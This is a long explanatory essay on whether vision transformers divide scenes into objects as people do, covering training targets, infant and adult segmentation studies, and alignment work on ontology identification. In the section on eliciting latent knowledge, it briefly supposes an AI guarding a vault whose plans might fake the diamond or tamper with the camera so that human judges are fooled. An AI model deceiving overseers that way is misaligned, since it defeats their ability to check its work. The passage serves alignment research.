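# Do vision models divide scenes into objects the way people do?

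## The question and the models it is put to

People see a scene as a set of separate things. Given a photograph of a mug standing on a plate, with a folded napkin beside it, most people would count three objects. A potter might instead count parts, such as the mug's handle and body and the plate's rim and well. A program that grouped pixels by brightness would merge a white mug with a white plate, and would split the napkin where the fold casts a shadow. All three divisions are consistent with the photograph, because each pixel records only the colour at one point. Something other than the pixel values must therefore determine that the mug and the plate are separate objects.

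Engineers who write software for cutting objects out of pictures face this difficulty. *Segment Anything* (2023), which introduced a Meta model that outlines whatever a user points at, notes that a click on a shirt may mean the shirt or the person wearing it, and counts either outline as valid. *SAM 3* (2025), which describes a later model in the same series, adds that a mirror may or may not include its frame. The model's developers collected test annotations from three experts and accepted more than one reading as correct.

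An object ontology is the set of things that a person or a model treats as separate units when representing a scene. The question is how closely the object ontologies of vision models match those of people. A vision model is a neural network trained on images. A neural network is a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes them step by step to bring the program's output closer to some target. Many vision models are trained without object outlines. If they still divide the table into mug, plate and napkin, the division must come from the pictures, the design of the network or the target.

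Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have their own reason to ask this question. John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* starts from the observation that people care about trees, cars and other people, and hardly at all about the raw light that reaches their eyes. An AI system, however, plans with its own internal representation. To make it avoid pedestrians, researchers must find what in that representation stands for a pedestrian, if anything does. This search is called ontology identification. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *abstraction as a generalization of algorithmic markov*, raises the question of why minds have a unit for a strawberry and a unit for a table, but none for half a strawberry joined to half a table. Pictures are convenient for studying this because people can say where the strawberry ends and researchers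 can look up what the model computed there.

### Patches, embeddings and attention

Most of the relevant models are vision transformers (ViTs). In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied the transformer, a network design first used for translating text, to images with as few changes as possible.

The model first cuts the image into square patches. A 224 by 224 pixel image with patches 16 pixels wide gives a 14 by 14 grid, or 196 patches. Each patch starts as 768 raw numbers (256 pixels with three colour values each). The model multiplies these by a table of learned weights to produce the patch embedding, the list of numbers that represents the patch. In ViT-Base, the smallest of the three models in the 2020 paper, the embedding also happens to have 768 numbers. The model then adds a second list that stands for the patch's position. At the start of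 training, these position lists hold no information about the two-dimensional layout, so the network has to learn which patches are neighbours. One further embedding, the class token, belongs to no patch and gathers information about the whole image.

All these embeddings pass through a stack of layers, twelve in ViT-Base. Every layer rewrites every embedding, so a patch's embedding can contain different information at layer 3 than at layer 12. Each layer has two steps. The first is self-attention. From each embedding, the model computes three more lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares one patch's query with the keys of all the patches, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted average of the values to the patch's embedding. A patch on the mug's handle can therefore take in information from the mug's body or from the napkin, in proportion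 to the weights. Each layer runs several such comparisons in parallel, and each is called an attention head. In the second step, a small network processes each patch separately.

Self-attention is thus the only way information moves between patches. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) infer that if a vision transformer groups patches into objects, the grouping must show up in relations between patches. The architecture has no component reserved for an object such as the mug. Patches also don't follow object outlines, so a patch at the edge of the mug contains some ceramic and some tablecloth.

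Researchers mostly use cosine similarity to measure how alike two embeddings are. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the lengths of both embeddings, where an embedding's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If embeddings had two numbers instead of 768, two patches on the mug might have the embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3). The products sum to 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. A napkin patch at (4, −3) would have similarity 0 with (3, 4), because the products sum to 12 − 12 = 0. The measure depends only on direction, so (3, 4) and its double, (6, 8), have the maximum similarity of 1. Embeddings that point in opposite directions have the minimum, −1.

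An affinity map shows how similar one chosen patch is to every other patch, with bright squares for high values. The Gram matrix is the table of similarities for all pairs of patches, and has 38,416 entries for 196 patches. *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (Adeli, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) uses both to look for objects in embeddings from the last layer. If a model divided the breakfast table scene as most people do, the map for a mug patch would be bright over the mug and dark over the plate. If the model grouped patches by their brightness in the image, the plate would be bright on the map too.

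Researchers usually make such measurements on a frozen model, one whose weights no longer change. They feed it images and record the embeddings, and sometimes train a small additional classifier, called a probe, to extract a particular piece of information from them. The alternative is fine-tuning, which further adjusts the model's own weights for a new task. Fine-tuning a model on outlines drawn by people would make it hard to tell whether it represented anything like objects beforehand.

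### What training rewards

The content of the embeddings depends on the pictures and the training target; this mechanism alone does not determine it. Vision models differ greatly in their training targets.

The oldest common target is a label. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their models to classify photographs, for instance into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled images. The network computes a probability for each category from the class token, and training raises the probability of the right one. The target includes only the object's name. If the label for the table photograph is "coffee mug", training does not reward the network for finding the mug's edge or detecting the napkin. It may even reward using the plate as a clue, if plates tend to appear with mugs.

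Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained OpenAI's CLIP on 400 million images paired with text from the internet. One network turns the image into an embedding and another does the same for the text. For a batch of N pairs, training raises the cosine similarity of the N true pairings and lowers that of the N² − N false ones, which number over a billion in a batch of 32,768. Training therefore rewards any feature of an image that helps to tell its caption from the rest. Captions often mention several objects and their relations ("a mug on a plate"), but they give no outlines and omit whatever the writer did not care to mention. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, argue on these grounds that text limits what a model retains about an image. Whether CLIP counts as supervised depends partly on how one uses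 the word. Radford and colleagues point out that four earlier papers used four different terms for similar methods: unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised.

Self-distillation trains a model without text. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) introduced one such method, DINO, in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*. Two copies of one network, the student and the teacher, receive different crops of the same photograph. The teacher gets two large crops, each covering roughly half the picture or more, and the student gets these and several small ones. Both networks convert the class token into probabilities over a set of unnamed categories whose meaning is not fixed in advance. Training adjusts the student so that its probabilities p_s for one crop match the teacher's probabilities p_t for another, by minimising −Σ p_t log p_s. The teacher's weights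 are a running average of the student's earlier weights. The two networks could match trivially by producing the same output for every picture, so DINO adjusts the teacher's output both to stop a single category from dominating and to stop the probabilities from flattening out.

This target rewards a network for using information that a part of a picture shares with the whole. The network has to give the same answer for a small crop that contains only the mug's handle as for a crop of most of the table. The target makes no reference to objects, but a network that connects handles with mugs would meet it more easily. Li and colleagues suggest that this consistency across crops may push the DINO models towards features of whole objects, but they say that the effect of different training targets needs further study.

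DINO's successors also have targets for single patches. DINOv2 hides some patches from the student, which must then match the teacher's output at those positions. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) scaled this method up to 6.7 billion weights. As training went on, classification kept improving, but the affinity maps grew noisy, with irrelevant patches becoming similar to the chosen one. To fix this, they added a penalty called Gram anchoring, ‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖², where X_S and X_G hold the patch embeddings, scaled to length 1, of the student and of an earlier version of the model. The embeddings can change freely as long as the similarities among them stay close to the earlier ones. This penalty does not refer to objects either. But Siméoni and colleagues chose an early version because its patch embeddings did better on tasks such as segmentation, which are scored by agreement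 with regions that people have marked. A little human judgement about objects may therefore influence the training.

Training pictures can also give a network a hint about objects, even without labels, when the photographer has framed a single thing that has a name. Caron and colleagues trained DINO without labels on ImageNet, whose photographs were chosen because each shows something with a name. Oquab and colleagues assembled the 142 million images for DINOv2 by searching the web for pictures similar to those in curated collections, including ImageNet. DINOv3 drew mainly on 1,689 million images filtered from about 17 billion on Instagram, but a tenth of its training batches contained only ImageNet images.

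Masked image modelling trains a network to predict hidden parts of an image. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) give the main network of their masked autoencoder (MAE) a random quarter of the patches, 49 out of 196. A second, smaller network, discarded after training, predicts the missing pixels. Training minimises the squared error on the hidden patches. In *BEiT*, Bao, Dong and colleagues (2021) hide about 40% of the patches, in blocks, and train the network to predict one of 8,192 visual codes for each hidden patch instead of its pixels. They argue that predicting raw pixels wastes capacity on fine detail and on relations between close neighbours. Both methods train the network to predict local appearance, and neither target specifies objects. Information about where the mug ends would help the network predict a hidden patch at its rim,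 but so would information about how edges and textures usually continue. He and colleagues hide so many patches to make simple continuation fail, and they interpret the plausible reconstructions as a sign that the model understands whole objects and scenes. They hypothesise that this understanding is linked to learning useful representations.

### Producing outlines, containing them and using them

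The statement that a model "has learned objects" can cover three claims, and the evidence for each is different.

The question may be whether a model can be the basis of a system that outputs object masks, where a mask is the set of pixels belonging to one object. The Segment Anything model outputs masks because its developers trained it to. Siméoni and colleagues instead kept DINOv3 frozen, trained further components on top of it, and obtained leading results in object detection and segmentation. In both cases, the training examples included decisions about what to outline. Good masks show that the whole system can reproduce such decisions, but not whether the frozen network had already separated a mug from a plate or the added components did so.

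A separate claim is that researchers can read object structure from the embeddings. One way to do this is with affinity maps, which need no further training. Li and colleagues used a probe, which takes the embeddings of two patches and estimates the probability that both lie on the same object. A small probe is less able to work out the answer by itself, but it still learns from human annotations and may pick up information that the model computes but does not use. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites a parallel from human vision. Scientists can decode the category of an object a person sees from activity across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise it.

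The strongest claim is that the model itself treats the mug as a unit, meaning that its later computations depend on which patches belong together. To test this, researchers have to change something inside the model and observe the result. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in vision transformers that count objects, the information probes can read from a layer can differ from the information the model uses. Probes could read the count accurately from final-layer embeddings of patches on the objects, but replacing those embeddings no longer affected the model's answer. Replacing the middle-layer embeddings flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them.

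Li and colleagues came closest to such a test for objects as units. They isolated the component of each embedding that their probe relied on and shuffled it among the patches of an image. Segmentation suffered, and the model did worse on its own DINO target, which suggests that the model uses that component. This inference assumes that the probe separates object membership cleanly from everything else in the embedding, which Li and colleagues call a simplification. They also state that they have not established a causal relationship between object binding (representing patches as parts of the same object) and performance on later tasks.

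## What people count as an object

Li and colleagues trained their probe on human annotations, so its results depend on what the annotators counted as one object. Even a small image can be divided in many ways. *Ideal Observer for Segmentation of Dead Leaves Images* (2025) gives 21,147 ways to sort nine pixels into groups, and about 4.7 × 10¹¹⁵ ways for an image of 10 by 10 pixels. People consider only a few of these, but they don't always choose the same one, partly because the word "object" has several meanings.

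The word "object" has four meanings that matter for comparing models with people. Gestalt psychologists study units that stand out because of how their elements look and where they are. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke studies bounded bodies that move as one. In everyday speech, an object is usually a single thing of some kind, such as a cup or a person. In computer vision, it is usually a region that an annotator outlined following a particular dataset's rules.

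### Units of appearance

In 1923, Max Wertheimer, a founder of Gestalt psychology, described several properties, now known as Gestalt cues, that make people see separate elements as one unit. Dots close together form a group (proximity), and so do dots of the same colour (similarity). Two line segments that continue each other across a gap look like a single line (good continuation), and a contour that almost encloses a region looks like a complete shape (closure). Elements that move together also seem to belong together (common fate). Kellman and Spelke (1983), in *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy*, remark that psychologists have found these principles hard to state precisely, although they still guide research. Several of them appear in *MindSet* (Biscione, Montero and colleagues, 2026), a toolbox for running psychological experiments on neural networks.

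People also tend to see one side of a contour as a shaped thing, the figure, and the other side as ground that continues behind it. In Edgar Rubin's drawing, the same contour can bound a vase or two faces in profile, and viewers switch between the two. People tend to see the convex side, the one that bulges outwards, as the figure.

The psychologist Egon Brunswik suggested that such cues work because they reflect regularities in natural scenes. In *A Database of Human Segmented Natural Images*, Martin, Fowlkes and colleagues (2001) checked this with photographs that people had divided into regions by hand for Berkeley's segmentation project. The closer together two points were, the more likely they were to be in the same region. Brightness was a weaker guide, since two equally bright points shared a region only about 60% of the time, compared with about 20% for points that differed most in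 brightness. Most regions scored high on convexity, measured as the region's area divided by the area of the tightest convex shape around it. The researchers could not check the convexity of figures separately, because the annotators had not marked which regions were figure and which were ground.

These numbers are only weak evidence for Brunswik's idea. People drew the regions, presumably using the same cues, so the statistics show that the cues predict how people divide scenes. They don't show whether the cues also predict which pieces of matter hold together.

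### Bodies that move as one

Spelke (1994) argues that physical principles guide infants' reasoning about objects. Cohesion means that a moving object stays in one piece and keeps its boundaries. Continuity means that it follows a single unbroken path through space and time, and includes solidity, which rules out two objects passing through each other. Contact means that objects affect each other's motion only if they touch. *Principles of Object Perception* (Spelke, 1990) also lists rigidity, which means that people see surfaces as parts of a rigidly moving object where they can. None of these principles refers to colour, regular shape or kind.

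Spelke studied infants because they are familiar with few kinds of objects. An adult who recognises a cello can work out where its hidden parts must be, which makes it hard to tell how the adult would divide the scene without that knowledge.

Kellman and Spelke tested 32 infants who were, on average, just under four months old. Half of them watched a black rod slide back and forth behind a wooden block that hid its middle. The two visible ends were in line, had the same colour and moved together. Infants look less and less at a display they see repeatedly, and usually look longer again when something new appears. Once an infant's looking time had fallen by half, the experimenters removed the block and alternately showed a complete rod and two rod pieces with a gap where the block had been. An infant who had perceived one connected rod behind the block should look longer at the two pieces.

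The infants hardly reacted to the complete rod and looked much longer at the broken one. The other 16 infants, who served as a baseline, had first seen two ends that were out of line, with only the top one moving. They looked about equally at the two test displays. For half of the participants, the object behind the block was actually two separate pieces, so the experiment measured whether infants took the visible parts to be connected, regardless of whether they were.

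The ends of the rod shared a colour, an alignment and a motion, and any of these might have led infants to see them as one object. In further experiments, Kellman and Spelke kept the object still, and infants looked equally at the complete and broken versions, even when the hidden object had a uniform colour, aligned edges and a simple shape. According to *Gestalt relations and object perception* (1993), infants in this situation seem undecided between one object and two. The direction of motion mattered little, as *Infant perception of object unity from translatory motion in depth* (1986) extended the result for the moving rod to movement up and down and towards or away from the infant.

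*Object perception and object directed reaching in infancy* (1985) reviews experiments with similar results for objects that touch each other. Infants perceived two objects as separate when one stood in front of the other with a gap between them, but as a single unit when they were adjacent, even if they differed in size, shape, colour and texture. A four-month-old might therefore see a stationary mug and the plate under it as one object.

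### Innate or learned

Researchers disagree about where this ability comes from. Kellman and Spelke compared three theories. Gestalt theorists held that the nervous system organises scenes into simple, regular forms without learning, so infants should use alignment and colour as soon as they can detect them. The result with the stationary rod counts against this theory. Jean Piaget held that children construct objects by acting on the world over their first two years, and he reported that infants do not reach for partly hidden toys until about six months. But infants in the rod experiment succeeded at four months, which is evidence against his view. Kellman and Spelke favoured a third theory, that infants have an unlearned conception of the world as made of connected things that move independently and persist, though they wrote only that perception "may depend" on it. Bremner, Slater and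 Johnson, in *Perception of Object Persistence*, describe innate core knowledge of objects as a dominant account.

By four months, however, infants have already spent a long time watching things move. In 1990, Alan Slater and colleagues gave newborns a version of the rod test and found the opposite preference. The newborns looked longer at the complete rod, as if they had previously seen two pieces. *The development of contour processing* reports that sensitivity to motion develops at around three to four months, and suggests that infants may build on it when they later learn to use proximity and alignment. Infants also join the ends of the rod more readily when the block is narrow. *Primary Cognitive Categories Are Determined by Their Invariances* states that the ability to keep a hidden object in mind is not innate and appears at around five months, though this is a different ability from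 joining two ends that remain in view.

The change with age is compatible with both positions. Newborns may not expect things that move together to be connected, or they may expect this but be unable to detect the motion well enough to apply the expectation. Papers on AI sometimes treat the question as settled. *Object Concepts Emerge from Motion* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites Kellman and Spelke for the claim that infants learn to perceive object unity rather than being born with the ability, but Kellman and Spelke's abstract leans toward the ability being innate.

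The order of development is less controversial. Smith and colleagues (2003), like Kellman and Spelke, summarise the early evidence as showing that four-month-olds use common motion, but not the alignment of edges or the goodness of the resulting form. The models DINO, MAE and CLIP learn from still images, so their training data never shows two parts of an object moving together. If they find objects at all, they must use the kind of evidence that was not enough for four-month-olds looking at a stationary rod.

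### One of a kind

People cannot always tell from motion and connectedness how many objects there are. Suppose a duck comes out from behind a screen and goes back, and then a ball does the same. An adult infers that there are two things behind the screen, because a duck does not turn into a ball. Wilcox (1999), in *Object individuation*, describes the general problem as determining how many distinct objects an event involves.

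In 1996, Fei Xu and Susan Carey showed infants two different toys that came out from opposite sides of a screen, one at a time, and returned behind it. They then removed the screen to reveal either both toys or only one. Infants who expected two toys should have looked longer when there was only one. Twelve-month-olds did. Ten-month-olds did not, and their looking times resembled those of infants who had not seen the toys come and go. But ten-month-olds did look longer at the single toy if they had first seen both toys at the same time, on either side of the screen. This suggests they could tell that there were two objects from their separate locations, but did not infer it from a difference in kind.

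Xu and Carey concluded that infants have a general concept of a physical object before they have concepts such as duck or ball that they can use for counting. But infants who already have these more specific concepts might also fail the test if they forget what the hidden toy looked like. *Infants’ Understanding of Object-Directed Action* distinguishes individuation, which is representing that there are two things, from identification, which also attaches features to them (a yellow ball and a pink bear). It reports that infants have trouble keeping features attached to an object that is out of sight.

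For adults, a kind term (a word for a kind of thing, such as "mug") determines where an object's boundary lies and how to count objects of that kind. "Mug" covers the handle but not the plate. But "handle", "tableware" and "place setting" are also kind terms, so kind terms divide a scene into objects only once someone has chosen which ones to use.

### What annotators outline

Dataset makers have to choose in advance which categories to label. COCO, a collection of everyday photographs that Microsoft researchers and their collaborators released in 2014, has outlines of individual objects in 80 categories. ADE20K, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, covers nearly every region of a scene and also labels parts for some objects. *Discovering and using Spelke segments* (Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, in which annotators search an image for whatever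 matches a category description and mark it.

Datasets of this type distinguish "things", which annotators can count, from "stuff", such as sky, grass or road, which has no natural units. Two cars get separate masks, but two patches of grass usually share one label. An annotated "thing" is not necessarily an object in Spelke's sense. Venkatesh and colleagues object that the masks may merge objects that can move separately, or split one object into parts. For their own test set, they started from existing outlines and removed the stuff, along with things that do not move in practice, such as kitchen sinks and traffic signs.

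### Six cases where the notions disagree

The four notions agree fairly well on an isolated mug but differ on other ordinary things. The annotation column follows COCO, including the "stuff" labels that researchers added later.

| Case | Gestalt unit | Spelke object | Kind term | COCO annotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug handle | Often a separate part, because the outline turns inwards where it joins the body | Part of the mug | Part of "a mug", but also "a handle" | Part of the cup's mask |
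| Logo on a bottle | A unit, if its colour stands out | Part of the bottle | "A logo" | Part of the bottle's mask |
| Plate with food | Several units, by colour and texture | Depends on the push: the plate carries the food, but the food can move alone | "A plate", "a pizza" | A mask for a pizza, none for the plate |
| Shadow | A unit, if its edge is clear | Not an object | "A shadow" | No mask of its own |
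| Rooted tree | A unit against the sky | Doubtful: it has a boundary, but does not come away when pushed | "A tree" | Stuff, so neighbouring trees can share one region |
| Flock of birds | One unit, by closeness and common motion | One object per bird | "A flock" or "a bird" | One mask per bird, with a shared "crowd" mask when there are many |

Shadows are the clearest example of something that fails Spelke's criteria. Van de Walle, Rubenstein and Spelke (1998) point out that two shadows blend when they meet, and that a shadow breaks apart when it passes from one surface to another. Both violate cohesion. A shadow also moves with the object that casts it, often without touching it, which violates contact. Yet a shadow may have a sharper edge than a mug beside it. Venkatesh and colleagues report that the Segment Anything model outlines shadows, camera lenses and logos on bottles. These outlines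 are mistakes if the task is to find things that move as one, but not if it is to find regions that stand out.

Some of the disagreement is about how finely to divide a scene. The handle and the logo each lie inside a larger object, so people who separate them and people who don't can still agree about everything else. The disagreement about the tree is harder to reconcile, because it is about whether there is an object there at all.

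### How far adults agree

Martin and colleagues tried to leave open which notion of an object people used. They asked people to divide photographs into pieces, each of which "represents a distinguished thing in the image", and suggested making between 2 and 20 pieces of roughly equal importance. The results in their paper come from 150 divisions of 50 greyscale images by ten students in a graduate computer vision course, who were told to act as naive observers.

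The number of pieces in the same image could vary by a factor of ten. Martin and colleagues interpreted this with the idea that a person perceives a scene as a tree, with a table setting that contains a mug that contains a handle, and may stop at any level when asked to draw outlines. They therefore designed a measure of error that ignores differences in level. Take a pixel p, and let R₁ be the region that contains it in one person's division and R₂ the region that contains it in another's. The error at p is

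E₁₂(p) = |R₁ \ R₂| / |R₁|,

the share of R₁ that lies outside R₂. Suppose one person outlines a mug of 100 pixels and another divides it into a body of 80 and a handle of 20. For a pixel on the handle, the error in one direction is 80/100, or 0.8. In the other direction it is 0, because the handle lies wholly inside the mug.

The local consistency error averages the smaller of the two values at each pixel, so finer division by either person adds no error. The global consistency error uses one direction for the whole image. Finer division adds no error if it is always by the same person, but it does if one person splits the mug and the other splits the plate.

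When two people divided the same photograph, the mean error between their divisions was 0.07 on the local measure and 0.11 on the global one. For divisions of different photographs, the mean errors were 0.30 and 0.39. A threshold of 0.12 on the local measure separated same-photograph pairs from different-photograph pairs, with only 5.9% misclassified. Normalized Cuts, an algorithm that groups pixels by contour and texture, had errors of 0.22 and 0.28 when compared with people, even though the researchers told it how many pieces to produce.

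People's outlines rarely cut across each other, and much of the variation is in how finely people divide. The measures exaggerate the agreement somewhat because they are very lenient. A division into single pixels, or one with only one region, would have zero error against any other division. The participants had also seen example divisions of simple images beforehand, which may have made their choices more alike.

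When annotators receive a list of names, they agree closely on the objects' outlines but not always on which objects to outline. *EPIC-KITCHENS VISOR Benchmark* (2022), which describes a dataset of kitchen videos, reports that five annotators worked independently on 186 images with 1,422 listed objects. The usual measure of overlap between two masks is intersection over union, the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in at least one. For the 940 objects that all five outlined, the average overlap was 90.3%. The paper cites about 80% for COCO's polygon outlines. But the annotators disagreed on whether to outline 187 of the listed objects, or 13%. The dataset's makers treat these disagreements as errors to correct, and some surely were oversights. The high overlap therefore shows that people agree on where a named thing ends, but it is little evidence of which things they would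 have picked out unprompted.

Hand-drawn outlines have other weaknesses as a record of perception. Vacher, Launay and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring uncertainty in human visual segmentation*, note that smooth movements take less effort than jagged ones, so people may draw smoother boundaries than they see. Existing datasets also did not measure how much one person's division varies from one attempt to the next. Vacher and colleagues replaced drawing with many small judgements. A participant briefly sees two dots on an image and reports whether they lie in the same segment. A program then looks for the probabilities that best explain the answers. If pᵢ[k] is the probability that point i belongs to segment k, the probability that a person puts i and j together is

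pᵢⱼ = Σₖ pᵢ[k] pⱼ[k].

If a dot on the handle belongs to the mug with probability 0.9 and a dot on the body with probability 1, the participant should answer "same" 90% of the time. In one natural image, uncertainty was high around branches in front of the sky, where participants sometimes grouped a point with the branches and sometimes with the background. The uncertainty map combined answers from eight people, so it may partly reflect differences between them.

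Two later studies from the same group produced maps for individuals. In *A Multimodal Framework for Understanding Perceptual Segmentation of Natural Scenes In Autism*, Williams, Biswas and colleagues (2025) tested 24 neurotypical participants and 13 with autism. They told participants how many segments to use, from two to five, and that there was no right or wrong division. The maps mostly followed recognisable things, such as a lizard, rocks and water. People disagreed about a splash in the water. Some made it a separate segment, some merged it with the water behind it, and others split it in two because something in front interrupted it. The similarity between people's maps did not differ significantly between the two groups.

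People were also inconsistent with themselves. In both groups, about 35% of answers conflicted with the map that best fitted the same person's answers. That is a high rate, since guessing would produce conflicts about half the time on a balanced set of pairs. Williams and colleagues attribute it to the ambiguity of the images and the short exposure of 150 milliseconds. They also found that the uncertainty varied across the image in a meaningful pattern, which random key presses would not produce.

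Biswas, Vacher and colleagues (2026), in *Natural scene segmentation dynamics reveal iterative Bayesian inference*, collected 58 segmentation maps from 21 people. The maps of a photograph of an elk were broadly similar, with segments for the elk, the water, the grass and the trees, but they differed in the details. Participants were slower to answer "same segment" for dots that lay further apart, and faster to answer "different segments". Biswas and colleagues explain both effects with a model that starts from the expectation that objects are compact and revises its division in steps, finishing sooner when the image fits that expectation. If they are right, proximity affects how people divide ordinary scenes as well as how they group dots in laboratory displays.

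Evidence on natural images is still limited. Coen-Cagli and Mamassian (2025), in *Are we ready to tackle perceptual segmentation of natural scenes?*, call current understanding of the subject rudimentary, even after more than a century of research on grouping. They also write that the impressive maps produced by machine learning still need to be aligned with human maps from same-or-different tasks.

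### Quine's rabbit

Even perfect agreement in such tasks would not show that people share an ontology in the philosophical sense. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who studies an unknown language without an interpreter. When a rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But the word might instead mean an undetached rabbit part, or a brief stage in a rabbit's life. The speaker would agree to "gavagai" on the same occasions under every translation, because rabbit parts and rabbit stages are present whenever a rabbit is. Pointing does not help, because pointing at a rabbit also means pointing at a part and a stage of it.

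The linguist could point at an ear and then at a foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. If the speaker says yes, that seems to rule out "rabbit part". Quine answered that the linguist must first translate the word for "same", and might translate it as "belongs to the same rabbit as". The linguist can always keep the "rabbit part" reading by changing other parts of the translation. Quine concluded that no behaviour determines what the word refers to, and that there is no further fact to discover.

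The dot experiments use the linguist's question almost word for word. A participant who answers "same" for the ear and the foot may be thinking of one rabbit, or of two parts that belong together. Infants' looking times are ambiguous in the same way. An infant who represented the rod as two parts that belong together would also find the broken rod novel.

One reply is that human learners do not consider all of these options. If infants treat matter that is connected and moves together as a unit before they learn words, a child who hears "rabbit" has a reason to apply the word to the whole animal. That helps explain how people come to understand each other. It does not refute Quine, because he could redescribe the infant's units as he redescribed the speaker's.

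Much of what Quine left undetermined, though, makes no difference when comparing models with people. A rabbit and a momentary stage of it have the same outline in a photograph, so no mask could distinguish them. People's behaviour does show which points they group together, how finely they divide a scene when left to choose, and where they waver. Researchers can compare these judgements with a model's embeddings without deciding what the units ultimately are.

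The human standard is therefore a set of divisions that vary with the notion of an object, the level of detail and the person. Experiments can measure this variation. Researchers call the agreement between groups of people the noise ceiling, and a model that agrees with people as well as they agree with each other has not failed. A model that separates the handle from the mug, or merges a splash with the water, still meets the human standard. One that joins half the handle to the napkin does not, because none of the four notions of an object produces that unit.

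## What it takes to find a human concept inside a model

Suppose a study finds that a vision model's embeddings separate a mug from a plate about as well as people do. The model may treat the mug as a unit, or its embeddings may only contain enough information for a researcher to construct that unit. AI alignment researchers encountered this distinction when they asked what happens to a system's goal if the system changes how it represents the world.

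### Moving a goal between ontologies

An early treatment is de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). Its main example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent then learns that the corridor has five positions. Its goal refers to a state in the old model, so the agent needs to translate that goal into the new model.

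The goal is a function U that gives a value to each state in the old ontology, O₀. If φ maps the new ontology, O₁, to the old one, then U(φ(s)) gives a value to each new state s. De Blanc's program searched for a φ, and a map in the other direction, that would make the two models match in what the agent sees and what happens when it moves left or right. In the best map it found, the ends of the new corridor mapped to the ends of the old one, and the new middle position mapped to the old second and third positions with a probability of about one half each. Under this map, the goal was still to reach the right-hand end.

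A probe is a candidate for φ because it maps a model's embeddings to human categories. But accurate labels aren't enough to meet de Blanc's requirement, because the translated states must also lead to the right consequences.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry on a website about AI alignment, illustrates the search for such a map with a machine that is supposed to make as much diamond as possible. Its programmers may not know what diamond ultimately consists of, or they may know this and still be unable to find diamond in the machine's model of the world. The second problem is the relevant one for vision models, because people know what a mug is but not which pattern in 768 numbers stands for it.

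A finer ontology also raises questions that didn't arise in the old one. Once the machine learns about neutrons, someone has to decide whether carbon-14, which bonds like ordinary carbon but is heavier, counts towards diamond. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, and argues that such decisions involve values as well as facts. A translation between ontologies can therefore be right in every clear case but wrong in borderline ones.

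### Translator and simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), made the problem more precise. It describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people judge the predicted videos. Some plans might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predicted video would then look fine, even though the AI's prediction depended on the diamond being gone.

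The proposed remedy is to train an extra component, the reporter, that answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" from the AI's internal state. People can train it only on cases where they are sure of the answer, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those. A direct translator converts the AI's own representation of the situation into human terms. If the AI records what is at every point in space, the translator finds the points occupied by the diamond and checks whether they are inside the room. A human simulator uses only the plan and the predicted video to work out what a person would believe after seeing them. The two reporters give different answers only when the plan and video would mislead a person.

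ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Christiano and colleagues use "ontology identification" for a special case, in which the AI reasons with a network of probabilistic variables that corresponds in some way to a human's network. The task is to find the correspondence. The term is now often used more loosely for finding human concepts in any learned representation.

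A probe trained on object masks drawn by annotators can succeed in the same two ways. It might read out a grouping that the model has already made, or it might compute the outlines itself from the colours, edges and textures preserved in the embeddings. Either probe would outline the mug, but only the first would reveal a unit that the model itself had formed.

### When there may be nothing to find

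A human concept can be found inside a model only if the model contains a counterpart to it. Christiano and colleagues discuss several kinds of ontology mismatch. In the worst kind, the AI's best model of the world has no variables for familiar things such as diamonds and robbers. They think a mismatch in basic physics, where people's model of the world is built from solid bodies and the AI's from atoms, is a useful picture but not very likely. They worry more about messy mismatches, where the AI's concepts are neither broader nor finer versions of human ones.

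It would be fairly harmless if a model divided the breakfast table into smaller parts than people do. A model with separate units for the mug's handle, rim and body would lack a unit for the mug, but joining the parts would produce one. A model whose units were bands of similar curvature running across both mug and plate would have no counterpart to the mug, although a probe might still recover the mug's outline. The natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts, implies that such cases should be rare.

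Some people in alignment doubt that "ontology" describes neural networks well. The word suits a mind that first sorts its input into categories and then reasons about them. A vision transformer may have no point where sorting ends and reasoning begins, since every layer builds new features out of earlier ones, or it may have several such points, each with a different set of categories. Christiano and colleagues agree that real models will be messier than a network of variables, but would find it strange if a method that works on messy models failed on a simple one.

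The objection weakens claims that a model has a single ontology, but we can still compare the model with people. The comparison only requires groups of patches that the model uses as units. A model might use such a group at layer 8 but not at layer 12, so any claim that it uses one has to specify the layer.

### Five tests

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) gives two conditions for saying that part of a model represents a concept. The part must become active for instances of the concept, and removing or changing the part must remove or change the concept's role in the model's predictions. For objects, it helps to divide these conditions into five tests.

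The most basic test is whether a researcher can read the concept out of the model's embeddings, for example by using the embeddings of two patches to tell if both lie on the mug. A model could fail this test because its last layers discarded most information about individual patches.

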